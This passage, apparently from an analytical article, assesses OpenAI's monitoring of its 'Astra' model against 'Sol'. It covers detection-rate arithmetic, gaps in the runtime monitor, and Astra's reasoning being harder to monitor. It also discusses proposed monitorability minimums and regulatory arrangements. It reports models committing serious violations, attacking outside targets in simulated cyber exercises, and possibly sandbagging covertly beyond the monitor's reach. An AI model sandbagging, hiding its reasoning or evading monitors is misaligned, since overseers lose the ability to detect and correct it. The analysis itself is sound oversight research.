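In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, detection rates of 80 per cent for Sol and 60 per cent for Astra would imply about 91 and 57 serious violations. The monitor would then have missed about 18 of Sol's and 23 of Astra's, so more of Astra's violations would have gone undetected even though it committed fewer. If Sol's detection rate stayed at 80 per cent, Astra's would have to be about 65 per cent for the monitor to miss equally many from each model.

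Nobody knows the actual rates, but the calculation shows why fewer flags alone don't justify weaker monitoring. The evidence that Astra is better aligned is also mixed, because Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol in AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises.

The added monitoring more clearly improves oversight. It covers Codex, ChatGPT and the company's Responses API, an interface for software developers. When the system detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. If outside use had no such monitoring before, even a monitor that catches half the violations is a large improvement.

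OpenAI acknowledges that the system has gaps. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it steps in. For some requests through the Responses API, it can't connect the separate steps of a task or pause the conversation automatically. The monitor also reads the same reasoning and actions that OpenAI tested, and Astra was generally harder to monitor in those tests even when both were available. Extending the system lets it check more of the model's work but doesn't restore the missing reasoning.

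OpenAI could have used the same system to monitor Sol, so a fair comparison would be between Astra and Sol with the new monitoring on both. Comparing a monitored Astra with an unmonitored Sol would credit Astra with a safeguard that either model could have had.

OpenAI's reasoning is fairly sound for destructive or unauthorised actions, which usually leave evidence whatever the model writes. It is much weaker for sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it probably couldn't catch this reliably if Astra tried to do it covertly. Undetected sandbagging matters most when a company uses a model for safety research or relies on tests of its dangerous abilities, and monitoring more customer conversations does little to help with either.

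### Has anyone set a minimum?

In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that the company didn't explain how it would define the limit. The limit is also conditional, since OpenAI could go past it if it had other evidence that it considered good enough.

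In an essay written three days after the release, Pachocki argued that confidence in safety has to constrain how fast companies scale up their models. The essay says OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed and calls for widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. It gives no threshold for monitorability.

OpenAI has already applied a minimum standard to security. In August 2026, it said that many training and evaluation jobs would remain paused until they met its new security requirements. This shows that a company can stop valuable work that falls short of a standard. However, security requirements are easier to check than oversight requirements, because a job either runs in the required isolated environment or doesn't.

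Competition makes it harder for one company acting alone to set a strict limit. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy its architecture and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

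According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safeguards and the findings of outside evaluators, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW mentions no minimum score for monitorability. Five samples can also easily miss a problem. If 10 per cent of outputs had one, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of the five showed it.

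TNW also reports that OpenAI has put the computing cost of monitoring its own systems at 20 per cent. If this means 20 per cent on top of the original cost, an efficiency change that cut the combined cost by a sixth would offset the monitoring. The figure is useful for budgeting, but we can't use it to work out how much of another means of oversight the monitoring could replace, because it doesn't show how many more violations the monitoring catches.

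Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, which creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The standards could include a minimum for monitorability, but the commitment as reported doesn't require one.

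None of these arrangements sets a numerical minimum for any means of oversight or a rate for exchanging one means for another. An exchange rate would be hard to justify until developers publish how often their monitors miss the same violations, but a minimum could come sooner.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines how a developer could use a model's written reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer first has to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. This is another reason to limit what a model can do without written reasoning, and a regulator could tighten the limit for models with access to more dangerous tools. Some models might need a second model to translate their reasoning into readable text, and the developer would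 have to test whether the translation was accurate.

For violations that models can already commit without written reasoning, a regulator could set a minimum detection rate for all the monitors combined. It might require them to catch at least 90 per cent of planted violations of each serious kind, with an outside auditor choosing the cases and counting the false alarms. Because of the margin of error, the monitors would have to catch about 93 per cent in a test of 400 cases to show that they meet this minimum.
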